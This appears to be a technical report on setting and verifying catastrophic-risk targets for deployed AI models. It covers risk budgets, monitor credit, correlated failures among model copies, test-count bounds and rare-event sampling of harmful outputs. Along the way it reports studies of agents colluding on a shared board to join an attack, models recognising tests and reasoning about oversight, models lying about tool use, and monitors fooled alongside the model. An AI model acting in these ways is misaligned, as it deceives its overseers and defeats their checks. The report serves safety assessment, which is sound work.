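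The exact formula assumes that failures are independent, but the R/N limit doesn't need that assumption, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the chances for each action. If p is the true average failure probability over all the actions in the deployment, keeping p at or below R/N therefore keeps the risk within R. Independence still matters when a developer estimates p from tests or multiplies it by the chance that a safeguard fails. Hundreds of failures could still happen at once, because R/N limits only the chance that any failure happens.

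### Dividing the risk among causes

If several causes could lead to the catastrophe, they have to share R. Aviation regulators gave a hundred causes equal shares. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating AI risk as it changes, divides a total failure probability δ equally among three components of risk and also among T future steps, so each component gets δ/(3T) at each step. The estimated risk must stay below that share by a margin that covers error in the estimate. If δ is 1% and there are ten steps, each share is about 0.03% before the margin is subtracted.

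*CENTRY* acknowledges that equal shares are easy to use but may be inefficient. A developer could give a larger share to a cause that is expensive to prevent, as long as the shares total no more than R. It would also be wise to reserve some of R for causes that nobody has listed. Ten equal causes in the example would each get a target of 10⁻¹² per action. To keep the numbers simple, we assume from here on that the whole one in 1,000 belongs to a single cause.

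### Crediting a safeguard

Suppose a monitor checks each action before it takes effect. A catastrophe now requires the model to attempt a harmful action and the monitor to miss it, so the model's attempt rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate must stay at or below 10⁻¹¹. If the monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000, independently of what led the model to attempt it, the model's own target relaxes a thousandfold:

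10⁻¹¹ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸

Now suppose that a further 1% of harmful actions defeat the monitor for a shared reason. For example, a misleading document might convince the model that an action is authorised and convince the monitor too. The monitor then misses that 1%, plus one in 1,000 of the rest:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

10⁻¹¹ ÷ 0.011 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

The model's target is about 10⁻⁹, roughly eleven times stricter than before. The last row of the table adds a second monitor with the same weakness.

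| Safeguard | Harmful actions missed | Target for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| One monitor, independent misses only | 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ |
| One monitor, plus 1% shared failures | about 1.1% | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Two monitors, plus the same 1% shared failures | about 1.0% | about 10⁻⁹ |

Two monitors would relax the target to 10⁻⁵ if they shared no failures, but the shared failures make the second monitor almost useless. The developer would gain far more by reducing the 1%.

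*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models groups of AI agents in a similar way. With probability ρ the agents are either all correct or all wrong, and otherwise they err independently. The model is easy to work with because it has a single parameter, which an analyst can estimate from how often pairs of agents err together.

Aviation is stricter about unproven independence. The FAA treats any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other" as a single failure. It also tells designers to look for common causes that could disable a system together with its safeguard, including errors in specification, manufacturing and maintenance. By that standard, the model would have to meet 10⁻¹¹ without credit for the monitor until the developer had shown that the monitor's misses were independent.

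### What an average hides

An average of 10⁻¹¹ could mean that all 100 million actions carry the same tiny risk. It could also mean that one query, which comes up once, has a one in 1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe and everything else is harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* covers both cases by giving each query its own elicitation probability pᵢ:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

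The total risk is one in 1,000 in both cases, but in the second it stays that low only if nobody repeats the query. If one user finds it and sends it 1,000 times, the chance of catastrophe rises to 63%. The paper finds that much of the risk at deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the second case is closer to what a developer should expect. An average also depends on the mix of queries, so a developer could lower it by adding millions of harmless ones without making any dangerous query safer.

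The FAA forbids a similar kind of averaging. If a failure can happen only in certain phases of flight, such as landing, the designer has to meet the risk criterion in those phases and may not average the risk over the whole flight. An AI developer could likewise set a separate target for actions taken with an administrator's password. If these made up 1% of all actions and carried all the risk, they could fail at a rate of 10⁻⁹ while the overall average stayed at 10⁻¹¹.

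### Copies of one model

Developers often run many copies of a model, and sometimes use one copy to check another. The copies have the same weights, so an input that misleads one will often mislead the rest. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured this across 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. If each agent failed on 1% of missions with that much overlap, both would fail on about 0.95%, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

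Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link, but choosing one from another vendor made no significant further difference. These failures were breaches of task rules and were many orders of magnitude more common than a catastrophe should be. The 90% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate the exact overlap in the tail, but it is still a strong reason not to assume the overlap is zero.

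Different models can also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. If two monitors each miss 0.1% of harmful actions, and every miss is among the hardest 1% of those actions, then each monitor misses 10% of the hard cases. Even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, 1% of the hard cases get past both monitors, or one harmful action in 10,000 overall. Multiplying the two average miss rates would give one in a million. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found this pattern when language models had to interpret teammates in the card game Hanabi. The joint error rate predicted from shared difficulty alone was 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate predicted by assuming independence.

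Measuring how often pairs of models fail together may understate how often a larger group does. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise failures predicted about half as many. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but the error would make a large set of safeguards look safer than it was. Using more capable models may not help, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve.

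One response is to assume the worst dependence between component failures that the measurements allow. Bhardwaj and colleagues do this by recording how often components fail together and calculating the lowest reliability consistent with the records. For a four-stage system, extra measurements raised the reliability they could guarantee from about 25% to 41%. Unlike multiplying the components' reliabilities, this method doesn't assume that failures are independent, but a guarantee of 41% is far below what a catastrophic-risk target needs. They also prove that when the model of dependence is wrong, more data makes the result worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong answer.

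The clearest real example of agents failing together rather than independently comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It studied OpenAI's agents during the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Participation on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a success, so each agent's chance of joining was neither fixed nor independent of the others' progress.

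About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one model, but shared weights can't be the whole explanation. The agents were communicating, and many had the same problem because their tasks were impossible. The 1,200 were only the agents that had found the board, so 700 in 1,200 isn't the rate for all the agents launched. The incident is a reason for a safety case to treat joint action as a separate cause with its own share of R. Exposure to it should be counted in batches of agents that run together, because one success can change what the whole batch does. If the developer in the example ran 1,000 batches and gave joint action the whole tolerated risk of one in 1,000, the target would be 10⁻⁶ per batch.

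### Common errors

A developer can easily mistake a per-query target for a per-action target. If each query leads to 20 actions, 100 million actions come from five million queries, and the target is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per query. Applying that figure to each action would allow a 2% risk of catastrophe, 20 times the 0.1% limit.

A subtler version of this error involves tasks with several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that tests usually measure single attempts, whereas deployment may involve a long series of them. The risk then depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose a dangerous task has three steps, and each try at a step succeeds 1% of the time. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs three successes in a row, and its chance of getting them in 1,000 tries is about 0.1%. If it keeps the steps it has finished, it needs only three successes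 in total, and the chance rises to 99.7%.

Exposure can also grow after approval. Suppose the developer expected the 100 million actions to be spread evenly over a year, but use grows by 20% a month. The deployment passes 100 million actions in the seventh month and reaches about 330 million by the end of the year. The risk is then more than three times the tolerated level, even though the model is no worse. The safety case should therefore treat N as a limit that triggers a new review. *Insuring Every Action* proposes something similar for individual agents. Each risky action uses up part of a fixed reserve, and an action that would use more than what remains can't go ahead as planned.

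Developers can easily count a safeguard twice. Suppose testers leave the monitor switched on and estimate that harmful actions get through at a rate of 10⁻⁸. If the developer then divides by 1,000 to credit the monitor, the system seems to meet its target with a rate of 10⁻¹¹. But the test result already included the monitor's effect, so the true rate is 10⁻⁸ and the chance of catastrophe over 100 million actions is 63%. The same error occurs if two teams each take credit for the same filter under different names.

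Finally, a target may apply to a proxy, an event that is easier to measure than the catastrophe. In its tests on dangerous chemicals, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* mostly used the probability of a specific sentence or keyword as a stand-in for useful instructions. A keyword is cheap to check, but useful instructions may leave it out and useless ones may include it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions of failure, the broadest of which includes gibberish. One model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, which would add 61,000 "failures" per million queries without anyone necessarily being in danger. To convert a proxy rate into a catastrophe rate, the developer has to estimate how often the proxy leads to catastrophe, and add the catastrophes that could happen without it:

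catastrophe rate = proxy rate × chance that the proxy leads to catastrophe + rate of catastrophes without the proxy

Tests that detect only the proxy can't measure the last term. A broad proxy causes more false alarms but makes that term smaller, so it is usually the safer choice when one missed event could be catastrophic.

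## What counting failures in tests can establish

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate is to run the system many times and count the failures. The developer hopes to count no catastrophic failures, but even a count of zero puts an upper limit on the rate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every test has the same probability p of failing and the tests are independent. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a bound at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

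(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n tests with no failures would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so the tester can reject those rates with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

In the earlier example of 100 million actions with an independent monitor, the model's own target was 10⁻⁸ failures per action. Demonstrating that rate requires 3 ÷ 10⁻⁸, or 300 million, tests without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure requires about 470 million tests.

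A model that only just meets the target would almost certainly not pass. At a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁸, 300 million tests produce three failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is 5%. For a model to have a 95% chance of passing, its true rate must be nearly 60 times lower than the target.

The bound holds only for the mix of inputs the tester drew from. Running 1,000 prompts 300,000 times each makes 300 million tests, but they can't detect a dangerous prompt outside the 1,000. The tester also has to recognise every failure. If a grader misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it can't recognise one kind of failure, no number of tests will bound the rate of that kind.

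### Self-driving cars

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the fatal accident rate for cars in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles, or about 10⁻⁸ per mile. A self-driving fleet would therefore need to drive nearly 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Even under aggressive testing assumptions, existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far.

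The required distance grows quickly as the claim gets stronger. Estimating a fatal accident rate to within 20% takes about 100 fatal accidents, or around ten billion miles at the human rate. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the public will want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Under the zero-failure bound, showing that a car is 1,000 times safer would take 300 billion miles. Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars* quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. With no deaths, 10 million miles would rule out only rates above about 30 times the human rate.

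*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Bishop, 2016), a safety engineer's comment on the RAND figures, suggests counting crashes instead of deaths. From RAND's graph, Bishop read that a million miles would give 95% confidence that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver, and 100 cars could cover that in a year. He argued that seat belts and airbags would continue to prevent crashes from becoming deaths. An AI developer could likewise count a proxy, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, but there is no long record of how often that leads to catastrophe, as there is for crashes and deaths.

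### The case against testing alone

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers began controlling aircraft and reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

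They then considered whether developers could establish the required rate faster by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of bug removal, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line continued, the program would reach the required rate once its developers had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The extrapolation fails even if the fitted line is exact, because developers must still find the bugs before they can fix them.

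In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in test records from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often and leaves those that rarely cause them. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

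Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, whose harm has no upper limit. They see a long run of the repaired software without trouble as the only way to gain confidence in the repair. This applies to AI models because developers often respond to a bad test result by training the model further. The new model may be safer, but a test run without failures on the old model doesn't bound the new model's failure rate.

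Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem, because its benefit depends on components failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can test independence at the necessary level. Suppose three separately written programs decide each output by majority vote. Each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer might conclude that the programs are independent and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Experiments can reveal that programs fail together too often but can't show that joint failures are rare enough for an ultra-reliable system.

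A flight computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing it in real time takes years. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 1.3 years of testing. A language model answering separate queries resembles the second system, because the developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a test costs one cent (an assumption for illustration), 300 million tests cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford. Without credit for the monitor, the target in the example is 10⁻¹¹ and the tests would cost $3 billion. Long agent tasks would cost far more than a cent each.

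In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years and agreed that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the "oracle", meaning whatever decides if an output is correct, are reliable enough. With 300 million outputs, a grader that raises one false alarm in a million leaves a manageable 300 cases for people to check. A grader that misses a whole class of disaster is much worse, and a larger test won't expose the problem. They also complained that readers had credited them with fixed limits such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They had never proposed any, because the feasible limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

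### What a prior belief can add

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything the developer knew before testing. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst can use knowledge of the system's design to choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates. The analyst then updates the prior with the test results.

With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible, Littlewood and Strigini derive a simple rule. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is

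t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures. The chance stays at or above 95% only for about the next 53 hours. After t₀ hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/t₀ per hour, the same as without a prior.

A more optimistic prior gives a more favorable result, but mostly because of the prior and not the test. Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. Under one prior that just meets this requirement, the analyst already puts the chance at 46% before the test, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

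Past success only weakly justifies such optimism. If a development method has worked n times out of n, and the analyst had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. The formula also assumes that the next product resembles the others, which is doubtful for an AI model with new abilities.

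### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most experts can't honestly specify a whole prior distribution, but they may be able to make a single statement, such as "I am 95% sure that this system has no faults." Many priors fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever gives the worst result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers the simple case of an expert who makes one such claim.

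Before any testing, the worst prior is bleak. It puts 95% on a perfect system and 5% on one that always fails, so the next action has a 5% chance of failing. A single clean test eliminates that possibility. After n clean tests, the worst place to put the remaining 5% is a failure rate of about 1/n. At a much higher rate, the tests would probably have caught the problem, and a much lower one would do little harm. The chance that the next action fails is then at most

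(0.05 × 0.37 ÷ n) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.37) ≈ 0.019/n

where 0.37 is the chance that a system with a failure rate of 1/n passes n tests. Reaching 10⁻⁸ takes 1.9 million clean tests, compared with about 100 million under the prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. But the result is an average. In this worst case, there is still about a 2% chance that the true failure rate is 1/n, which is more than 50 times the target.

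According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if an expert is 95% confident that the system has no faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely, whereas the ignorant prior gives only even odds of another n. Much of this assurance comes from the expert's confidence, which limits the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours to 5% before any testing. In the worst case, n failure-free hours of testing lower that limit only to 3.6%.

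In conventional engineering, the 95% comes from examining how the system works and how it was built. Bloomfield and Rushby think machine learning systems cannot yet be understood well enough for this. The belief is also hard to state for a language model. A model that samples its output gives a huge range of texts a nonzero probability, so "no faults" would have to mean "faults too rare to matter over the whole deployment", which is close to the claim the developer set out to prove. Bloomfield and Rushby would start with a modest claim and extend it as a staged release adds operating experience, but that also depends on a justified prior. Until someone can supply one, conservative Bayesian inference is more useful to an AI developer for showing how much a safety case depends on belief than for reducing the number of tests.

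### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Test records can also help to estimate how much a tester has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations)

Suppose 200,000 test conversations produce 200 failures, and the tester sorts them by cause. Eight causes appear once and the rest appear repeatedly. Each of the eight failures with a one-time cause would have revealed a new cause if it had come last, so the chance that the next failure has an unseen cause is about 8/200, or 4%. Unseen causes therefore produce failures in about 8 of every 200,000 conversations, a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵.

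This estimate covers all the unseen causes together, which is useful when there are many of them. If there are a thousand causes at 10⁻⁸ each, such a test is unlikely to reveal any particular one, but their total rate is 10⁻⁵, and two of them would probably turn up. However, the estimate can't establish a total rate far below 1/n. If no cause appears exactly once, the formula gives zero, but the data are still consistent with very rare causes whose total rate is up to about 3/n, as in the zero-failure bound.

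The estimate also gives no information about severity, so the unseen 4% might be new kinds of rudeness or might include a catastrophe. It depends on how the tester sorts the failures, too, because merging the eight single cases into an "other" category would reduce it to zero without changing the model.

### OpenAI's simulated deployment

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most detailed recent attempt to count AI failures before release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and another model graded each reply for the known kinds. The share of bad replies served as the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once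 the model was released, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including sexual content, help with violent crime, fabricated facts and lying about tool use. It excluded business customers, API traffic, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore apply mostly to ordinary chat, where a model has fewer chances to do serious damage than an agent does.

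Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

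For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They expected their simulation to beat the simple assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model, GPT-5.2. The results didn't support this. The simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the forecasts by Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 replies.

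| Behaviour | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simple alternative does well when rates change little, as many did between these two models. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A safety case mostly concerns changes, so this counts in the simulation's favour, although 11 categories is a small sample.

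The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It did this 21 times as often as forecast, while assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that a perfectly faithful simulation would have cut the largest error for GPT-5.4 to a factor of about 2.5, and say they have since fixed the difference they suspect mattered most.

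### Whether the model can tell

Simulation has a clear advantage over conventional tests because a model is much less likely to recognise it as a test. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own earlier work came from tests. It identified 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones on both measures, and on how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested.

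Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and networks that may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it then stood, past tool responses and read-only network services, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. This is encouraging for common behaviour, but it doesn't show that the imitation reproduces the unusual states in which an agent might do something disastrous.

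### Rates thousands of times lower

The study also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in real traffic at a rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ or higher. An audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. The zero-failure bound for that many conversations is 4 × 10⁻⁶, about seven times lower. The researchers used a weaker threshold because they assumed only that the audit would catch any behaviour appearing at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, and would be very unlikely to appear fewer than ten times.

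There is little evidence so far for even the assumption about ten appearances. The only evidence that the audit works is that it would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common failure, before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. The threshold also applies to each kind of failure separately, so ten new kinds just below it could together affect almost 0.03% of conversations.

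A target of 10⁻⁸ is nearly 3,000 times lower than this threshold. To reach it by the same method, OpenAI would have to audit about two billion conversations, and to reach 10⁻¹¹, about two trillion. The actual rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and the correlation of 0.91 in that range is no evidence that forecasts would be accurate for behaviour thousands of times rarer. Forecasts can also be consistently wrong and still correlate with the true rates. If every forecast were a tenth of the true rate, the correlation on a logarithmic scale would be perfect.

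More conversations would have made the forecast for calculator hacking more precise but wouldn't have corrected it, because the fault was in the environment. If a developer estimated a rate of 10⁻⁸ with a similar error, the true rate would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the risk in the 100-million-action example would be about 2% instead of 0.1%.

To detect rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the bias. They add that even this would not be enough if a new model's abilities create dangers that old conversations don't adequately reveal.

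## Measuring rarer failures by sampling where they are likelier

When failures are rare, nearly every test in a plain count passes. A tester can learn more by running cases where failure is more likely and then correcting the estimate for that choice. Importance sampling and subset simulation both do this, and their estimates are based on measurement. Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models. The best-checked results reach rates of about one in a billion, but for events much simpler than a catastrophe.

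### Importance sampling

Suppose an agent fails whenever a task combines three unusual features, such as an expired password, a misleading file name and instructions in two languages. Each feature appears in 1% of real tasks, independently of the others, so the failure rate is 0.01³, or 10⁻⁶. If a tester ran 4,000 tasks drawn at random from real use, there would be a 99.6% chance of seeing no failures. The tester instead builds tasks in which each feature appears half the time, still independently. One task in eight then has all three, and 4,000 tasks produce about 500 failures.

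Such tasks are far commoner in the test than in real use, so each failure should count for only a small fraction of one. That fraction is its weight, which is the probability of the task in real use divided by its probability in the test. Each feature is 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 times as likely in real use, so a task with all three has a weight of 0.02³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. The estimated failure rate is

500 × (8 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ 4,000 = 10⁻⁶.

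The same correction works for other test distributions. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, and let f(x) be 1 if the case fails and 0 if it passes. The true failure rate is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all cases, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) doesn't change it:

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × f(x)

The tester can measure the right-hand side, which is the average weighted failure among cases drawn from q. The two sides are equal as long as q gives some chance to every case that could fail in real use.

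How precise the estimate is depends on the weights. With n test cases and a true rate μ, its variance is

(average of [weight × f(x)]² under q − μ²) ÷ n.

In the example, this gives a typical error of about 4%. Plain sampling would need roughly 570 million tasks to match that. The example is unusually favourable because every failure has the same weight, so the only uncertainty is how many failures turn up. If the weights vary widely, the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes the cases with the largest weights.

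The perfect test distribution would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single test would measure it exactly. Building that distribution requires already knowing which cases fail and how likely each one is, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### When the prompt is what varies

A language model can fail rarely because few prompts cause failures, or because the same prompt only occasionally gets a bad answer. Most of these studies measure only one kind of rarity.

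In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) varied the prompt by feeding three small models random strings of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They tested methods for estimating the probability that a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. They picked tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they knew from running about 4.3 billion random prompts, and gave each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

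They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which means recording a model's internal values (its activations) on ordinary prompts, fitting a probability distribution to them and calculating how often that distribution would produce the rare token. The better of their two extrapolation methods split the activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumed the parts were independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turned 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both importance sampling methods estimated the true probabilities more accurately than either extrapolation method, though the better extrapolation method still beat plain sampling.

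This is early evidence for measurement over extrapolation, but the test makes all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating the rate of a catastrophe has no true probabilities to fit a formula to. The reference probabilities are also imprecise at the bottom of the range, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

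Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used prompts closer to real ones. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They counted a failure when the majority vote across several of the model's attempts at the same version was wrong.

The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers exploited this with the cross-entropy method. They first drew all names and numbers equally often, then drew those common among the failures more often in the next round, and repeated this ten times. They used the final distribution for importance sampling.

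For one model and problem, sampling where failures were likelier reached the same precision as plain sampling with 156 times fewer runs. Most savings were less than tenfold, and almost nothing was saved where failures were common and spread out. The paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, but most of the measured rates were between about 10⁻⁴ and 2.6 × 10⁻². Where a million tests found no failure, the researchers reported an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, based only on counting tests and failures.

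Their check was also not fully independent. The billion simulated tests behind the reference reused a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers for each version of a problem. If a model gives a particular wrong answer to one version only once in 10,000 tries, that answer is probably missing from both the estimate and the reference.

### When the answer is what varies

A model that samples its output can refuse a harmful request hundreds of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

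To estimate these elicitation probabilities with fewer answers, they sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They also blended the copy with the original, so that any answer the original could give remained possible. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴.

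The reference consisted of 10,000 plain samples per request. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, those samples would contain only one harmful answer on average. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, including those with the rarest failures. Some estimates were far below 10⁻⁴. For one request for ways to demean someone, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², which 10,000 samples can't confirm. Another model's estimate for the same request was exactly zero, presumably because none of the sampled answers counted as harmful.

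When that request was reworded, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. Even if only one user in a million chose the new wording, it would contribute about 300 times as much risk as the original. A failure rate for deployment has to average over prompts as well as answers, so a precise estimate for one prompt is only one term in that average.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report the strongest test of importance sampling on a model's answers. They trained an altered copy of the model to make a chosen event more likely, with a penalty to keep the copy from drifting too far from the original. They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Each event had a separately estimated reference probability.

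For one family of events, defined by the presence of chosen tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, even counting the training of the copy. But the estimates were rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error across repeated runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for events rarer than 10⁻⁷. With an error that large, a developer aiming for 10⁻⁸ would want an estimate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ or lower. These events are also much easier to recognise than a catastrophe.

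Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sampled rare outputs without building an altered model. They gave a small model trained on children's stories the opening of a tale about a rhinoceros, and estimated how often the continuation would be extremely hard or easy to read, or extremely probable or improbable. Starting from one continuation, they repeatedly cut it at a random point and had the model rewrite the rest. They always kept the new version if its score was more extreme, and otherwise kept it with a probability that fell the further the score moved back towards normal. They then combined samples collected under different strengths of this preference for extreme scores, weighting them to cancel its effect.

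The lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports that eight million generations included some with properties expected once in a hundred trillion samples (10⁻¹⁴). The comparison with plain sampling used about 4.1 million continuations, so it can't check estimates much below 10⁻⁶. Dorman and colleagues also found that doubling the number of steps changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full size, but they think those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

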